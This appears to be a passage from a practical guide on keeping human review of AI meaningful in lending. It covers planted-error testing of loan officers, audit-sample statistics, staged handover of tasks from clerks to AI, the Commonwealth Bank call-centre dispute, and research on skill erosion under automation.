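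Suppose an officer catches 30 of 50 planted errors. Her measured catch rate is 60%, but luck affects any sample of 50. A common approximation for the 95% margin is

*margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

where *p* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of planted errors. Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 13.6 percentage points, so her true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 46% to 74%. For a margin of five points, the lender needs 1.96² × 0.24 ÷ 0.05², or about 370 planted errors.

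If an officer reviews 40 files a day and 3% of them contain planted errors, she will see 1.2 such files a day and need more than a year of working days to see 370. A team of eight would see that many in about eight weeks. The lender can therefore measure the team's performance fairly precisely but should be careful about ranking individual officers.

The total also hides differences between types of error. In this invented result, the officer's 60% comes almost entirely from the easy ones.

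| Planted error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | Share of the AI's real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits swapped | 20 | 18 | 90% | 20% |
| Last year's salary used | 15 | 9 | 60% | 30% |
| Bonus counted as regular income | 15 | 3 | 20% | 50% |

Her catch rate, weighted by how often the AI actually makes each mistake, is 0.2 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%, or 46%. The 20% in the last row is uncertain, because three catches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 45%. That rate is still low enough to justify training her on bonuses or having software look for them.

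Planted errors measure only how often officers catch the AI's mistakes. A second officer should also decide every file the first one changed, without knowing which answer came from the AI, to show how often the first officer was wrong to override it.

### What airports have learned

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. Their X-ray machines insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of real luggage, and the screener learns straight away whether a suspicious object was a test. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners would almost never find anything without these images, so the tests also keep them in practice.

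Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The false threats appeared on about 3% of bags. They measured reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, took about 100 images per screener in the earlier years. Over the whole period, reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images and reaching 0.9 took 481. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score affects anyone's job.

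Screeners with better scores also did better when people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. But screeners found projected threats more often than real items, of which they caught 79%. A lender should therefore treat its planted-error result as a likely upper limit on the share of real errors its reviewers catch, and occasionally send a complete test application through from the first upload. The ICO suggests a similar "mystery shopping" exercise, which uses deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

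Part of the difference may come from artificial-looking tests. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. About a third looked wrong in some way. Some showed a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. A lender can ask a few officers to guess which files are tests. If they guess well, they may be learning to spot tests instead of errors.

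The tests can also become too easy. Over the four years, screeners' scores rose and bunched near the top, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

Planted errors should also appear regularly instead of on one training day a year. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people's alertness fades quickly after they catch a mistake.

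### Why override rate and review time mislead

Many lenders will look first at the *override rate*, the share of AI outputs that an officer changes, because software records it automatically. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates four possible outcomes of a review: the reviewer follows a correct AI, corrects a wrong one, follows a wrong one, or overrides a correct one. The override rate counts corrections of a wrong AI together with overrides of a correct one, so it mixes good changes with bad ones. The following results are invented and cover 1,000 files each.

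| Officer | AI errors | Caught | Wrong overrides | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, with a good AI | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 4 |
| Ben, with a poor AI | 100 | 15 | 5 | 2% | 90 |
| Carla, with a good AI | 20 | 18 | 60 | 7.8% | 62 |

Ana and Ben have the same override rate, but Ana leaves 4 errors and Ben leaves 90. Carla leaves the lender with more than the 20 errors it would have had without her, even though she might look like the most independent reviewer.

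Review time is slightly more informative. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people spent about as long on wrong figures as on correct ones. But Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect, so longer reviews do not necessarily cause more catches. Very short times are more useful, because nobody can compare three pay slips with a bank statement in eight seconds. An eight-minute review is weaker evidence of a careful check, since the officer may have spent some of that time answering email.

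Asking officers how sure they are isn't a reliable way to tell whether they catch errors. Among participants who missed a hidden defect, 79% rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A lender should read override rates and review times alongside the planted-error results, and investigate a sudden change in any of them.

### Warning signs and responses

| Warning sign | What may be wrong | First response |
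|---|---|---|
| Override rate falls while the queue grows | Officers are skimming, or the AI has improved | Compare planted-error results before and after, and lower the daily limit if they have worsened |
| Officers catch fewer planted errors late in a session | Tiredness or boredom | Shorten sessions or switch officers to other work |
| Most officers miss the same type of error | Nobody taught them the rule, or the screen hides the evidence | Fix the rule or the screen before adding a second reviewer |
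| Planted catch rate passes 90% | Officers are very good, or the tests are too easy | Replace the easiest tests and check whether officers can recognise them |
| Two officers often disagree about the same file | No common standard | The head of lending decides the rule and writes it down |
| Officers study likely approvals but click through low scores | Rejected applicants get no real review | A second officer decides a sample of the refusals without seeing the score |
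| Officers rarely use the "waiting" button | They expect a penalty for delay | Check what their appraisals and bonuses reward |

The second-to-last of these signs comes from ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which describes hiring managers who weighed successful candidates' scores, profiles and answers but rejected low-scoring candidates with a click. An average over all applications would have hidden this difference, so a lender should report its measures separately for approvals and refusals.

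These results should go to someone in the independent second layer of oversight that Baum and Laux suggest, and that person needs the power to add officers, change the screen or stop the AI system until the review works. An officer can't lower her own caseload or rewrite the lending rules, and a manager with a target for fast approvals has a reason not to make those changes.

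## Revise the allocation as models, staff and rules change

An allocation that suits this year's AI system, applicants and staff may not suit next year's. The lender needs a way to move a task from one human role to another in small steps, and to move it back if results get worse.

### Moving a task in stages

A person can decide each case, approve every AI result, review only selected cases, or monitor the process and step in when something goes wrong. Reading income from pay slips could pass through all four roles. Suppose a lender receives 400 applications a week and decided before starting that at most 1% of the figures in files no clerk checks could be wrong.

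| Stage | What the clerk does | What the AI does | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running alongside | Reads every file without seeing the AI's figure | Reads the same files, but nobody uses its figures | Errors are within the limit in the files that would go unchecked |
| Full review | Approves or corrects every figure | Proposes a figure, which waits for her | The limit still holds, and clerks catch most planted errors |
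| Selective review | Reads unreadable or conflicting files and a random sample | Enters all other figures itself | Several months of samples within the limit |
| Monitoring | Watches reports of errors and volumes, and reads a random sample | Enters every figure, and asks applicants to replace unreadable pages | None, as this is the last stage |

Engineers often call the first stage *shadow running*. It uses this week's applications, including late uploads and odd photographs, whereas the initial performance test used old files. The lender pays for the clerk's full time as well as the AI. Software can pick out the files where the clerk's and the AI's figures differ, and a second clerk can settle those. She should also read some files where the figures agree, because the first clerk and the AI may have made the same mistake, such as counting an annual bonus as regular income.

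Shadow running can't show how the clerk behaves once the AI's figure is on her screen, so full review comes next. Full review also lets the lender check that the software holds each application until she approves it.

How long a stage should last depends on how soon errors show. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners about AI in software engineering. A developer of crew-planning software for airlines found AI most valuable in handling live disruptions, where feedback arrives within seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where it takes weeks. Similarly, a lender would learn much more from three months of selective review about misread pay slips than about unaffordable loans, which may take longer than that to go wrong.

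Almost all the practitioners said that humans now normally approve the AI's output before it takes effect. Many expected to move towards monitoring, but few had done so. An engineer who worked on underwater vehicles wanted to keep people in the loop at first, then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. The retail bank requires a person in the loop for all its AI systems. Its engineering lead admitted that this held back the benefits, but called it a deliberate trade for lower risk. The researchers conducted the interviews in March and April 2026 and found some of the participants through their own contacts. The interviews are decent evidence of how experienced engineers think about the move to monitoring, but they don't show that gradual release prevents errors.

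Some tasks should stop partway, such as refusals if the lender believes it owes rejected applicants a decision by a person.

### What a clean audit proves

Once clerks stop reading every file, a random sample of the unchecked files is the lender's main evidence about the rest. If the AI gets a share *p* of those files wrong, the chance that *n* random files contain no errors is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 files is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A clean sample of 300 would therefore be unusual if the true rate were 1% or higher, and the lender can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Tan's figure of 299 files comes from the same calculation. After a clean sample of *n* files, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*. If the clerk finds one error in the 300 files, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and with two errors to 2.1%.

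If clerks check 100 of the 400 weekly applications, about 15,600 a year go unchecked, and even a 1% error rate could leave 156 of those with the wrong income.

The test is also hard to pass. An AI system that gets 0.5% of files wrong would have no errors in a sample of 300 just 22% of the time. The lender could instead read 628 files and allow up to two errors. This would support the same claim about the 1% limit and raise that system's chance of passing to 39%.

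A clean sample is weak evidence if the manager kept sampling until she got one. Over twelve monthly samples of 300, a system with an error rate of 1% has a 45% chance of at least one clean month. The lender should fix the sample size and the date in advance. If the auditor notices only 70% of errors, a clean sample of 300 supports an upper limit of about 1.4% on the error rate. Even if she notices every error, the limit for applicants with several jobs is nearly 5% when only 60 of the 300 files come from that group.

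The lender also needs a rule for restoring full review. The table assumes an auditor who reads 100 random unchecked files a month and misses nothing.

| Restore full review after | Chance of a false alarm if the error rate is still 0.5% | Chance of noticing in one month if it has risen to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| One error | 39% | 95% |
| Two errors | 9% | 81% |
| Three errors | 1% | 58% |

For pay slips, two errors seem a reasonable trigger for restoring full review. The lender could do that the same day and read another 200 files to find out whether errors have really increased. For a task where one mistake could cost $50,000, it should probably act after the first error.

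In *The agentic enterprise*, consultant Jon Chen offers a simpler rule, which is to remove a checkpoint or replace it with a spot check if people approve at least 95% of outputs. But a high approval rate, like a low override rate, may only mean that the officer misses errors, and removing her review would leave them all in place. Chen also suggests giving every checkpoint an end date, which is useful if managers examine the evidence on that date but risky if they let the review lapse without doing so.

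### Events that reopen a decision

The audit evidence applies only while conditions stay roughly the same, so the lender should list in advance the changes that would lead it to reconsider the allocation.

| Event | Why the old evidence may no longer apply | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor releases a new model version | Errors may move to files that used to be safe | Run the new version alongside the old one |
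| Customers or fraud patterns change | The audit contained few cases like the new ones | Review every case in the affected group |
| A serious error or complaint occurs | The selection rule missed a kind of error | Review all similar cases until someone finds the cause |
| A law or supervisory rule changes | A voluntary check may become compulsory, or the reverse | Check every task whose record mentions the old rule |
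| Experienced staff leave | The measured catch rate was partly theirs | Test their replacements with planted errors |

Organizations should also review the allocation when they give the AI more authority. The underwater engineer told Bosch and colleagues about a team that extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. In a later trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. A lender takes a similar risk if it raises its automatic approval limit from $2,000 to $5,000 because of a clean audit that included no loans above $2,000.

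Gradual changes may never set off any of these triggers. Applicants might slowly shift from salaried work to several part-time jobs, with no single month looking unusual. A scheduled review, perhaps every six months, prompts someone to compare this year's applicants with last year's.

### Who decides

The head of lending knows the work best, but cutting reviews improves her budget. She sees the savings this quarter, while the errors harm applicants or show up a year later as another department's losses. Even if she is honest, she may too readily accept figures that support cutting reviews.

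A 2025 dispute at Commonwealth Bank of Australia shows how such figures can mislead. In July the bank announced 90 job cuts and linked 45 of them to a new AI voice bot for incoming customer calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but staff told their union that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* states that the bank refused to share its call volumes, so the union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

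The bank reversed the 45 cuts in August. It told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the workers stay, move to other jobs in the bank or leave with a payment. The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the bank conceded calls had risen.

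The bank's statement described a mistake about how many staff it needed and did not address how well the bot answered. It therefore doesn't show that the bot failed, though people sometimes cite the case as proof that it did. Chen, for instance, writes that customers flooded the bank with unresolved issues. The bot may even have done what the bank claimed. If demand grew by 5,000 calls a week and the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would still have had 3,000 more to answer. The case is better evidence that a bank should watch the whole workload for several months before it cuts jobs, and that the people answering the phones may notice a mistake before managers do.

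The bank has since split every role into tasks and skills, according to the adviser Neely (2026) in *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task*. Such a map helps a bank see what each job contains, but it would not have predicted how many customers would call.

At the lender, the head of lending could propose a reduction in review, and a risk manager with no stake in the savings could draw the audit sample and decide whether to agree. Clerks and officers should see the figures before the decision and be able to challenge them. None of these people should decide alone, because reviewers may fear for their jobs and a risk manager has nothing to lose from an unnecessary check. Any one of them should be able to restore review immediately, because restoring it is more urgent than reducing it. A thirty-person firm without a separate risk manager could ask its outside accountant to draw the sample.

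### How automation weakens its overseers

The lender may not be able to return to human work if the AI gets worse, although every stage of the procedure assumes that it can. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, using the example of industrial plants. An operator who takes over from an automatic system needs manual skill to control the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. Both depend on practice, which the automation has taken away, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one".

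The timing makes this worse, because people usually take over when something has already gone wrong and the normal procedure may not work. They then need more skill than someone running the plant on an ordinary day. At a lender, clerks would return to reading pay slips just when the AI had started misreading a new layout and hundreds of doubtful figures were already in the files.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest example in finance. An accounting firm in northern Europe had used software for seven years to track clients' long-term assets and how they lost value. When the firm dropped the software to simplify its computer systems, it found that its accountants had forgotten how to do the work by hand and had to relearn it slowly on the job. Rinta-Kahila told iTnews, in *AI and skillsets*, that this caused major problems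 for clients. The software was not modern AI, and the researchers relied on interviews instead of measuring skill before and after. The case is still worrying for any lender, because the researchers found that neither workers nor managers may notice skills eroding while the software is running.

Medical researchers have measured performance directly, with conflicting results. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who used cameras to look for growths in the bowel. After the centres began using AI that marks possible growths, the doctors still did some examinations without it. In those examinations, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 22.4% of patients during the three months after the AI arrived, down from 28.4% in the three months before.

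That is a large fall for such a short time, and lost skill may not fully explain it. The two groups of patients differed, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the finding a "contested first signal".

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

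| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from those before, once adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in other examinations that week, and that the effect may fade once doctors stop using it. The trial was too small to rule out a modest lasting loss, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

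An experiment with a reading task also suggests that part of the effect is immediate. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had just lost their AI help solved 76% of the remaining problems, compared with 89% for people who never had it. They also skipped more problems. One session is too short to lose the ability to read, so they had probably become less willing to make the effort. A lender's clerks may therefore do badly on the first afternoon of a system failure even if they still have their skills.

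The Norwegian doctors recovered more easily than the accountants, perhaps because they had kept doing the examinations themselves while the AI pointed things out, whereas the accountants had handed over the whole task. If this is the reason, a clerk who reads the pay slip and then compares her figure with the AI's will keep her skill longer than one who only approves figures.

New staff may never acquire the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice programmers. Those with AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding faults, and they didn't work significantly faster. A practitioner in financial analytics told Bosch and colleagues that AI made senior engineers more productive but juniors less effective, because the juniors couldn't judge its output. The retail bank had begun to track its employees' loss of skill, but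 most of the organisations in the interviews had no systematic response to the problem.

### Reserved cases and drills

The most direct remedy is to have people do some real cases without AI. If the lender reserves 5% of its pay slip files for this, clerks read 20 a week, or 1,040 a year. At four minutes a file and $30 an hour, their time costs about $2,080. Errors add about $1,820, because in the earlier three-way test, errors by clerks working alone cost $1,750 more per 1,000 files than errors by the AI alone. The total is roughly $3,900 a year.

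When clerks work on reserved files without AI help to stay in practice, the AI can still read the same files without showing its figures, and a second clerk can settle any difference before the application moves on. This protects applicants from mistakes clerks make while practising. If the lender chooses the files at random, they also count towards the audit. The studies of doctors and accountants don't show how many cases a person needs to stay in practice, so the lender has to watch for a decline in clerks' accuracy on the reserved files.

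Drills prepare staff for a failure. A good drill gives clerks a batch of old files in which the AI has misread a new pay slip layout, and measures how long they take to notice and to separate the good figures from the bad. Two hours for four clerks would cost $240, plus the time to prepare the files. Switching the AI off for one day each quarter would be a weaker drill, because a planned day of ordinary files leaves out the difficulty Bainbridge described. Clerks would have to read about 80 files by hand that day, which takes a little over five hours.

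New loan officers need a longer and more expensive remedy. The lender could have each new officer decide 200 applications without AI before she reviews any AI recommendations. At half an hour per application and $60 an hour, this costs $6,000 per officer, plus a senior colleague's time to check her decisions. A manager under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to skip this training, since the benefit may not appear until the senior colleague retires.

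The lender does not have to preserve every skill. If it has a second AI supplier ready and no longer relies on clerks to check pay slips, it can reasonably let the clerks fall out of practice. It should then remove "clerks read the pay slips by hand" from its emergency plan.
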